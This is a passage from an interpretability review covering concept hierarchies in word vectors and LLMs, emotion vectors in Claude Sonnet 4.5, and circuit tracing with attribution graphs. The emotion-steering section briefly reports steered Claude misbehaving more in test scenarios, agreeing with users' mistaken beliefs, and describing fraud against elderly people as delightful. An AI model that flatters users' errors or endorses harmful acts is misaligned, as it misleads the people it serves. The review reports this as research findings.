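A model trained to predict text might arrange its words in this way simply because related words occur together, much as a one-layer transformer can learn topics from such patterns. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, develop this idea into a theory. For two words i and j, let P_ij be the probability of finding them near each other in a text, and let P_i and P_j be the words' overall frequencies. They measure co-occurrence by

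M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

This is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they occur together three times as often, and never more than 2.

Their central assumption is that, apart from noise, M_ij depends only on the distance between the two words in WordNet. "Flower" and "tree" are two steps apart, because one has to go up to "plant" and down again. In English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart, the average did fall with distance. It roughly followed the curve

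f(d) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235 d)

so each additional step reduces it to about 29% of its previous value. The decline remained when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose closest common ancestor was at the same level.

Co-occurrence shapes the geometry of word vectors in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector regardless of context. The dot products between these vectors approximate M, so M determines how the vectors are arranged. Nava and Wyart study the eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector gives every word a position along one axis, and its eigenvalue measures how far the words spread along that axis.

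They prove two theorems about trees in which every branching point has two branches and all branches are equally deep. The first theorem is that each axis can be one of two types. Either all words at the same level have the same position on the axis, or the axis contrasts the two branches at a single branching point, with opposite positions for the two branches and zero for every word outside them. This follows from the tree's symmetry, because swapping "plant" and everything below it with "animal" and everything below it leaves every distance unchanged. A word outside a branching point is equally far from that point's two branches, so their opposite contributions cancel.

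The second theorem gives the order of the axes. If co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, all words have the same sign on the axis with the largest eigenvalue. Among the main contrasts, those at higher branching points have eigenvalues at least as large as those at lower ones. The contrast between plants and animals therefore comes before the one between birds and fish. In the proof, the matrix for a small branch is one corner of the matrix for a larger branch, and extending a symmetric matrix in this way can't reduce its largest eigenvalue.

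### A worked example with four words

Take "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Each word is at distance 0 from itself, 2 from its sibling and 4 from its cousins. The fitted curve gives:

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| tree | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| bird | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
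| fish | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

An eigenvector is a list of positions that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. If all four words have position 1, each row adds up to 1.967 + 0.166 + 0.014 + 0.014, so the eigenvalue is about 2.16. With plants at 1 and animals at −1, the terms for the other group are subtracted, and the eigenvalue is 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014, or about 2.11. With "flower" at 1, "tree" at −1 and both animals at 0, it is 1.967 − 0.166, or about 1.80. The contrast between "bird" and "fish" also gives 1.80.

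| Axis | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Shared by all four words | 2.16 |
| Plants against animals | 2.11 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |

The coarse split comes before the fine ones because it puts siblings such as "flower" and "tree" on the same side. Their 0.166 then counts positively, whereas it counts negatively when the axis separates them. The two fine splits are equal, so any mixture of them is an equally good axis. In real data, small amounts of noise determine which mixture appears.

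The coarse split's lead over the fine splits looks small here because the example leaves out the general words. With "organism", "plant" and "animal" included, the same curve gives about 3.47 for the shared axis and 2.71 for plants against animals, while the fine splits stay at 1.80. "Plant" is one step from both "flower" and "tree", so it strengthens their contrast with animals but adds nothing to the contrast between them.

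### Tests on word2vec and Gemma 2B

Nava and Wyart compared these predictions with word2vec-style vectors, which they calculated directly from the Wikipedia counts, and with the whitened unembedding rows of Gemma 2B. They sampled trees of 15 words from the WordNet hierarchy, with up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 starting words, and measured how much the leading axes of these vectors overlapped with the predicted ones. They compared axes in groups because equal eigenvalues leave the single axes undefined.

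In both sets of vectors, the overlap was well above the level for shuffled words. It was also higher than the level for words shuffled only within a tree, so the result doesn't just reflect which words were sampled. The match for Gemma is more informative because Gemma was trained to predict text, not on the counts, whereas the word2vec-style vectors come from the same counts as the fitted curve.

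The words were favourable cases, since Nava and Wyart kept only single-token nouns and used filters to avoid ambiguous ones. They also found an overlap in middle-layer activations from Gemma and a small Llama model, which was above chance but much weaker. For these activations, they gave the model only the word, with no sentence around it, and looked at a single layer. A better choice of layer or context might show a stronger overlap.

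They then repeated Park and colleagues' cosine test, including the separate 70% samples, on vectors constructed from the fitted curve alone, without a language model. They did not design these vectors to keep "animal" fixed while bird changes to fish. The cosines were still close to 0, as they were for Gemma, though with more variation, and a random parent again moved them away from 0. We would therefore expect near-right angles from any method that reproduces how often words occur together, so the test does not show a mechanism specific to hierarchy.

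It is still unclear where Gemma's geometry comes from. Nava and Wyart argue that the arrangement may be useful to a model but doesn't arise because of that. Their experiments show that co-occurrence is enough to produce it in simple word vectors. But Gemma learned from whole contexts, not from pairs of words, and the theory doesn't yet cover how a transformer learns. Both accounts may also be partly right, because a direction that arises from word statistics can still be the one that later changes bird to fish.

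Park and colleagues' theory requires exact right angles, so any deviation must come from noise or imperfect learning. In the co-occurrence model, the angles are only close to 90 degrees even without noise, and the splits should be ordered from coarse to fine. The overlap in Gemma's unembedding supports that order, which Park and colleagues' theory doesn't predict.

### Parent concepts in the middle layers

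*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Sakata and colleagues, uses a method called Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE) to examine the layers in which the model computes that Tokyo is in Japan. Neither theory covers these layers in much detail. LHE also works for names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

LHE starts from a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of". Let s be the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in an earlier layer, and let o be the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" in a later layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 12 and 21. The model's own computation turns s into o, and LHE approximates it by a linear map:

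o ≈ W s + b

Sakata and colleagues find W by calculating how small changes in s would change o and averaging the results over eight training examples. They fit a separate map for each subject area and level of the hierarchy, such as from countries to regions.

The map runs from child to parent, but an editor who wants to change Tokyo's country needs a direction in the space of child activations. LHE therefore runs the map backwards:

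v = W†(o − b)

where W† is an approximate inverse of W. Averaging v over examples with the same parent and scaling the result to length 1 gives the parent direction, such as "part of Japan".

The inverse keeps only the strongest directions of the map because inverting the weak ones would amplify noise. Suppose W doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.01. An exact inverse would halve the first coordinate and multiply the second by 100, along with any noise in it. The approximate inverse drops the second coordinate. In Llama 3.1 8B, LHE worked best when it kept about 150–250 of 4,096 dimensions, although Sakata and colleagues found this range using the test examples.

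They tested LHE on places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, using only relations the model had identified correctly in a multiple-choice test. To check whether the map generalises, they fitted it on some branches and tested it on others. For places, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

### Parent directions compared with averages

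The test measures accuracy as the share of children for which the correct parent's direction has the largest dot product with the child's activation. It also measures causal success, which is whether an edit changes the model's prediction. To move Paris from France to Germany, Sakata and colleagues subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany at every layer. The edit succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

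They compared LHE with two other ways of finding a parent direction. One is the average activation of a parent's children, which is the same kind of centre as a difference of means uses. The other is a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that learns to separate the children of different parents. They also measured side effects, meaning the share of correct answers about an unrelated third concept that became wrong after the edit. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

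| Parent direction | Accuracy | Causal success | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the children | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| SVM | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| LHE | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

LHE had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations of four models and five subject areas, and the highest causal success in 18. Averaging had small side effects partly because its edits changed little overall. The SVM is a more useful comparison, since LHE had much higher causal success with almost the same side effects.

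An average probably does worse because it includes everything the children have in common. For example, the averages for Japanese and Chinese cities both contain "city" and "Asia", which don't help tell the two countries apart. LHE mainly keeps what the later layers turn into the name of the parent. However, region centroids alone were enough to change an entity's continent, so how well an average works depends largely on how finely the researcher needs to distinguish parents and how they apply the average.

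Causal success is a lenient measure because the new parent only has to rank above the old one. In a related test, Sakata and colleagues ranked the intended parent among all the answer choices. LHE raised the share of cases in which the intended parent ranked first from 1% to 31%. So in most cases, the edit moved the model somewhat towards the new parent but didn't make it the top answer.

One control tested whether the method recognised only a concept's level and not its particular parent. Accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.007 when each child was given a wrong parent from the same level at test time. A method that recognised only the level would have scored about the same on both sets of labels. But any method that is right 75% of the time must score poorly on labels that are all wrong, so this control adds little evidence beyond the original accuracy.

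They also replaced each edit with a random direction of the same length, which reduced causal success from 0.56 to 0.0014, so the size of the edit can't explain the effect. This too is an easy control to pass, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost unrelated to countries or professions. The SVM's 0.35 is a better baseline for judging how much LHE adds.

### Where reading and changing a parent come apart

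LHE can't always change a parent that it can read. The following results use only the examples that all four models answered correctly, so the figures for Llama differ slightly from those above.

| Subject area | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, causal success | Qwen3 14B, accuracy | Qwen3 14B, causal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
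| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

For organisms, LHE read the parent slightly more accurately in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B, but its edits succeeded less than a quarter as often. Qwen might use other directions or take the answer from prompt positions that the edit doesn't reach. Sakata and colleagues chose the edit strength separately for each model, so the gap can't come from a poorly chosen shared strength. For research topics, causal success was below 0.20 in all four models.

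The directions that work also depend on the subject area. With one map for all subjects and levels, accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B was still 0.66, but causal success fell to 0.36. Using one map per subject raised these figures to 0.72 and 0.51, recovering most of the loss, while using one map per level raised them only to 0.69 and 0.38. When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map on one subject and tested it on another, they could often still read the parent, but causal success fell sharply and was close to zero for some pairs of subjects. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a single "parent" direction, or set of directions, that controls what a thing belongs to in every subject.

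Different subjects nevertheless seem to arrange their concepts similarly within their own subspaces. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes of the point clouds by tracking how points join into groups and loops at increasing distances. The average difference between two hierarchical subjects was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical subject and a baseline of random vectors or ordinary text. This is only modest evidence for a shared hierarchical shape, because the five subjects have other things in common, such as consisting of names and categories. A collection of unrelated names would have been a closer comparison.

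### Effects on higher ancestors

If a model represents a hierarchy and not just separate pairs, moving Tokyo to France should also move it to Western Europe and Europe. Moving it to China should leave it in Eastern Asia and Asia. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent and then asked the model separately about each level. For locations in Llama 3.1 8B, when all three levels should have changed, the success rates were:

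| Parent direction | Direct parent | Two levels up | Three levels up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the children | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| SVM | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| LHE | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

In one successful case, an edit that moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also made the model rank Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. When only the direct parent should have changed, LHE changed it in 42% of cases and left each of the two higher levels unchanged in 85%. Averaging preserved the higher levels slightly more often, at 87%, but a weak edit would also leave them mostly unchanged.

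With every method, the continent changed more often than the country. If the model inferred the continent from the edited country, we would expect the opposite, since an error about the country would carry over to the continent. A more natural explanation is that the direction for France overlaps heavily with those for "Europe" and "Western Europe", so adding it moves the activation towards Europe even when it doesn't reach France. This would fit the idea that a specific concept includes its parent, which may also be why sparse autoencoders can absorb a general feature into specific ones. But this explanation doesn't require the refinement to be at right angles to the parent, and LHE doesn't test for that.

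The effects were only partly consistent across models and subjects. On average, LHE succeeded in 30–45% of the cases in which an ancestor should have changed, depending on the model, compared with 16–30% for the SVM and 20–26% for averaging. These figures combine separate questions about each level. An edit might change the country for one city and the continent for another, so the averages don't show how often a single edit changed a place consistently at every level of the hierarchy.

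## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, represents similar emotions with similar vectors. The vectors differ most in how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. Adding them to the model's activations changes what it writes and which tasks it says it prefers. The arrangement of the emotions is weaker evidence about the model itself than these effects are, because much of that arrangement is already present in the words of the stories researchers used to make the vectors.

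### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 emotion words. For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey it through actions, dialogue, thoughts and bodily sensations. Because all emotions shared topics, differences between their averages should have little to do with topic.

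The researchers ran the 205,200 stories through Claude and averaged the residual stream activations in each story from the 50th token onwards. They then averaged over all stories about an emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions:

v_e = m_e − (average of m over all 171 emotions)

where m_e is the average activation for emotion e. Finally, they removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

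Suppose there were only four emotions and three dimensions: whether a character has a feeling, how pleasant it is and how intense it is.

| Emotion | Average activation | Emotion vector |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | (6, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Calm | (6, 2, −1) | (0, 2, −1) |
| Angry | (6, −2, 1) | (0, −2, 1) |
| Sad | (6, −2, −1) | (0, −2, −1) |
| Mean | (6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The subtraction removes the 6 that all four emotions share. Each vector therefore describes how one emotion differs from the average emotion, and omits what makes it an emotion. A direction for emotion in general would be the mean for emotional text minus the mean for unemotional text. If the unemotional mean were (1, 0, 0), this direction would be (5, 0, 0). It can't be recovered from the 171 vectors, because they always add up to zero.

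The vectors also depend on which emotions are on the list. If "afraid", at (6, −2, 1), replaced "calm", the mean would move to (6, −1, 0.5). The vector for "sad" would then change from (0, −2, −1) to (0, −1, −1.5), even though the activations for sad stories stayed the same.

### Clusters and axes

Sofroniew and colleagues divided the emotion vectors into ten clusters with K-means. One cluster contains 20 kinds of joy, and another contains 25 emotions related to anger. The largest, which Claude named "Fear and Overwhelm", has 41 members, and the smallest has only "amused" and "playful". Some clusters group dissimilar emotions, such as "proud" with "vengeful" and "amazed" with "terrified". The researchers chose the number of clusters, so it is weak evidence of how many groups of emotions Claude has. In open models, too, the theme of emotions covered several neighbouring regions.

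The first principal component of the vectors accounts for about 26% of their variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for about 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). For 45 emotions rated in a human study, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with valence, and the second had one of 0.66 with arousal. Almost 60% of the variation lies outside these two components. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and intense but belong to different clusters.

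### The same axes in open models

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the same procedure with Gemma 2 27B and new stories by Claude. This version of Gemma has had no training as an assistant. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using one set of stories from each. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used existing texts with emotion labels instead of generated stories. The correlations of single components with valence and arousal were:

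| Study | Model | Texts | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stories by Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | Stories by Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Stories by Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Stories by Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Stories by Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
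| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Stories by Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Sun, Yan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Labelled texts | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The last five rows report each correlation at its best layer, which makes the correlations look somewhat stronger. The ratings also differ between studies, and those in the last row come from Llama itself. Even so, a valence axis appears in every model, while the arousal axis is much less reliable.

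The disagreement about arousal comes partly from the number of emotions used. When Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions, the number Sun, Yan and colleagues used, arousal was no longer on the second component in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell therefore does not count the arousal axis as replicated. Sun, Yan and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.87 by combining several components, but with only 27 emotions such a combination can fit the ratings fairly easily. In a harder test, they projected 44,728 single words onto their axes. The correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, perhaps because a word's intensity depends on its context.

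The boundaries between clusters are fuzzy. Hollowell ran K-means on Gemma's vectors from 50 random starting points and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Pairs of Gemma runs scored 0.69 on average, and Gemma's clusters scored almost as high against Claude's, averaging 0.66. Joy, anger and fear matched best.

Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* follows emotions through a story. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate stories for six emotions after each sentence, and calculated a centroid of activations for each emotion. On a two-dimensional map, these centroids had roughly the same arrangement as human ratings of valence and arousal. This adds little evidence for the two axes, because there were only six points and the arrangements were compared by eye. The researchers also recorded activations at the ends of sentences without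 asking the model about emotions. Their more distinctive result was that these activations moved along a curved surface as the mood of the story changed.

### Where the axes could come from

Generated stories might exaggerate the axes. Claude was asked to include body language and physical sensations, so its stories about fear are full of racing hearts and shaking hands. The results for arousal in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B suggest that the stories matter, since both models had correlations about two to three times as high with Gemma's stories as with Apertus's. But each set had only nine stories per emotion, so chance differences between the sets could explain part of the gap, even though it appears in both models. The valence axis can't come only from generated stories, because it also appears with the labelled texts.

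Hollowell tried to rule out an effect of the stories by measuring which emotion vectors were active on the same tokens of other text. Vectors with similar directions tended to be active together, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two kinds of similarity. This is a weak test, because two vectors that point almost the same way will have similar dot products with nearly any activation, whatever text the researchers used to make them.

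In a better test concerning language statistics, Hollowell repeated the procedure using only Gemma's embeddings for the tokens in the stories, before any layer had processed them.

| Measure | Embeddings only | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Word choice is therefore enough to produce much of the valence axis and group near-synonyms, whereas arousal depends much more on the layers. Embeddings are also learned during training, so this isn't a pure measure of word statistics. Sofroniew and colleagues say they would expect a similar structure from a simple embedding model, and they treat the geometry mainly as a check that their vectors are sensible.

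### What early and later layers represent

Sofroniew and colleagues calculated the cosine similarities between all emotion vectors at each of 14 layers, then compared the layers. The vectors' arrangement relative to each other was fairly stable from early-middle to late layers. In Gemma 2 27B, the arrangement in the first 12 layers had a similarity of about 0.89 to the arrangement at layer 31. This rose to 0.98 in layers 22–26 and 0.999 in layers 27–34.

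The valence axis can be less stable than the arrangement as a whole. In Apertus-8B, the correlation between the first component and valence was close to zero until about halfway through the model. In Gemma-4-E4B, it was high in early layers and then collapsed, although the overall arrangement changed only gradually. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the information about valence is still there. The first component captures the largest source of variation, which may be a difference between emotions other than valence in those layers.

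In Claude, the vectors respond to different things at different depths even while their arrangement stays similar. Early layers mostly represent the emotional tone of individual words. Early-middle layers represent the emotion in the current phrase, and middle-late layers represent the emotion relevant to the words that come next. The evidence comes from prompts that differ in a few words:

| Prompt | Early layers | Later layers |
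|---|---|---|
| A marriage has been "really hard" or "really good", followed by the same plans for a party | "Happy" differs at "hard" or "good" but hardly at all during the party plans | The difference continues into the party plans |
| A user has taken 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and feels great | No clear difference | "Terrified" is more active for the higher dose |
| A user is or is not feeling an emotion | The emotion's vector is active at its name in both cases | Its activity falls to almost zero in the negated case |
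| One person is calm and another is not, and the text later mentions one as "her" | Little activity at "her" | The vector for that person's emotion becomes active |

These examples show a clear difference between early and late layers, but they show less clearly where the two middle stages begin and end. Another experiment, which used only eight prompts, supports the claim about upcoming words. The emotion vectors' activity at the colon after "Assistant", just before Claude's reply, had a correlation of 0.87 with their average activity during the reply. Their activity at the end of the user's message had a correlation of 0.59 with that average.

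### The words and situations that match each vector

Vocabulary projection shows which words the vectors promote and suppress:

| Vector | Promoted | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | excited, excitement, exciting | silence, anger, angry |
| Desperate | desperate, urgent, bankrupt | pleased, amusing, enjoying |
| Sad | grief, tears, lonely | excited, excitement |
| Guilty | guilt, conscience, shame | interrupted, calm, surprisingly |

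None of the lists for 12 emotions includes a general word such as "feeling" or "emotion". We would expect this if subtracting the mean removed what all emotions have in common.

The lists for Gemma 2 27B are similar but contain more word fragments and words from other languages. Hollowell also tracked the rank of each vector's own emotion word among 256,000 tokens. The median rank improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23, close to where the arrangement of the emotions settled. Hollowell did not check whether words for other concepts become readable at the same depth, so the change may not be specific to emotions.

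To test whether the vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words, Sofroniew and colleagues varied one number in a prompt. In one case, the number was the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking for back pain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels. Only the number changed, so the vectors must have responded to what the dose implied.

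The token that activates an emotion vector most strongly is a poor guide to what the vector represents. For 90 of Gemma's 171 vectors, this token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word, although the surrounding passage usually fitted the emotion. Random directions had such tokens at the top even more often, so this is partly a general problem with looking at extreme values.

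### Steering with emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors while Claude completed the sentence "He feels", using a steering strength of 0.5 relative to the average length of the activations. Each vector made its own emotion word more likely and the other emotion words less likely. When asked "What just happened?", the steered model didn't make up events like those in the stories, so the vectors don't seem to carry the stories' plots.

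To measure preferences, the researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. The activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity's description had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's score. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

They then steered on the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, Claude would choose an activity with a 212-point lead about 77% of the time, and one 303 points behind about 15% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the score change each vector caused had a correlation of 0.85 with that vector's original correlation with preference. All 35 vectors were applied at the same strength, so a general disturbance can't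 explain this pattern.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because strong steering also changed how Claude described the activities. At a strength of 0.3, the "blissful" vector made it call defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, Claude wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from Claude losing track of what the activity was.

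Steering with the emotion vectors changed preferences strongly only in the middle layers, although the vectors' activity predicted preferences about equally well at other depths. The model therefore seems to have used the emotion representations for this choice mainly in the middle layers.

Much weaker steering, at strengths of up to 0.1, changed Claude's behaviour in test scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" or away from "calm" made serious misbehaviour much more common, while steering the opposite way made it rarer. Valence alone can't explain these effects, because in one scenario steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced misbehaviour. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, and steering away from them made it harsher. In some cases, the "desperate" vector changed what Claude did without any visible emotion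 in its text.

Steering along broader axes also works in an open model. When Sun, Yan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards positive or negative valence, a separate model's ratings of its text changed by +0.75 or −0.73 on a five-point scale. Steering towards higher or lower arousal had less even effects, with changes of +0.50 and −0.16. Steering valence in either direction also raised arousal, so the two axes didn't control completely separate properties of the text.

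### Whose emotions the vectors represent

The vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, and they are active for users and fictional characters as well as Claude, so they are not a record of Claude's own mood. In dialogues where the two speakers had different emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors for the current speaker and another for the other speaker. The two sets were almost at right angles but arranged the emotions similarly. Relabeling the human and the assistant as "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same vectors.

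The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which speakers hid or didn't express their emotions. The classifier did well on similar dialogues, but the ordinary texts that activated it most had little emotional content. Claude may have no such state, may represent it nonlinearly, or may use attention to retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier tokens when needed.

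The emotion representations seem to come mostly from pretraining. The vectors' activations before and after Claude was trained as an assistant had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Assistant training made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles the effects of human emotions and depends on the model's representations of emotion concepts. The study does not settle whether Claude feels anything. A model needs some representation of fear to predict what a frightened character will do next, whether or not it can feel afraid.

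## From active features to the next word

An active concept affects the next word only through what later layers do with it. Researchers can trace these effects from feature to feature, and in a few well-studied examples, suppressing or replacing one group of features changes the answer as the trace predicts. The traces are incomplete, and the method gives useful results for only some prompts. Still, they suggest that a model can represent a concept without mentioning it because the concept's effect depends on which later features respond to it.

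### A more readable copy of the model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced Anthropic's method for following features through a model. They build a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the feed-forward layers. Whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations, a transcoder takes a feed-forward layer's input and predicts its output, again with only a few features active at once. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. For layer l,

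a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1, l) a(1) + D(2, l) a(2) + … + D(l, l) a(l)

Here x(l) is the residual stream vector, a(l) lists the activations of the features at layer l, and ŷ(l) is the predicted feed-forward output. The matrix E(l) determines what the features respond to, and D(k, l) contains the vectors that features from layer k write at layer l. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

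The copy is imperfect. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement model gave the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they add whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes" and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but may compute it differently.

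### Attribution graphs and supernodes

With attention and normalisation frozen, each feature's direct effect on a later feature's input is linear. An attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from node s to node t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s → t) adds up every linear path from what s writes to what t reads, including paths through attention heads. The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

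Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 3. A "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2, and a "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 and the same weight contributes 1.5. Neither is enough alone, but together they total 3.5, so "say Austin" becomes active. A concept can therefore be strongly active without activating a particular output feature, because another input is missing.

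Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers manually merge features with related meanings and similar roles into "supernodes". Unlike most SAE clusters, a supernode groups features by what they do on one prompt.

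### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this from similar sentences, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

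In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. Both the Texas and "say a capital" features then contribute to "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that the model uses a shortcut alongside these steps.

The researchers tested the graph on the original model by suppressing one group at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not Texas. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

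The same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" activates features for California. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because the answer changed to the new state's capital even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Features for places that aren't US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this computation.

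The changes in the answer are more informative than the changes in other features. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer agree with the graph by construction. They chose the labels and supernodes before running these tests, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

### One antonym in three languages

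The prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' and its French and Chinese translations lead to different words with the same meaning. In all three, one group of features represents the operation of finding an antonym, and another represents smallness. Together they activate "say large" features that aren't specific to any one language. A separate group represents the language of the text, and its features combine with "say large" to produce the word for "large" in that language.

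Lindsey and colleagues replaced each of these groups in turn:

| Original group | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Synonym | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Small | Hot | An antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The antonym of "small" in the other language |

The features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. Concept copying heads in Llama-2-7b likewise carried meanings across languages. However, the synonym features changed the answer only when they were several times as active as in their original prompt, which put the model in an unusual state.

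The languages also share features only partially. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. English seems to be the default, since the "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on English words than on their translations.

Features can lie close together and still have opposite roles, as the antonym and synonym features do. The direction each antonym feature reads has a positive dot product with the direction every synonym feature reads, and the directions they write are at most slightly opposed. A researcher who grouped features by angle could easily put both kinds in the same group.

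### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a graph can't show where the missing information came from. If an important part of a computation is in the errors, the features may make the rest look simpler than it is.

The method also freezes attention, so the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. In the antonym example, the antonym features seem to affect "say large" mostly by changing where heads attend, so the graph leaves out a crucial step. Ameisen and colleagues suspect a similar gap in a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". The model completed the acronym correctly, but "National" had almost no influence in the graph, possibly because it mainly affected attention.

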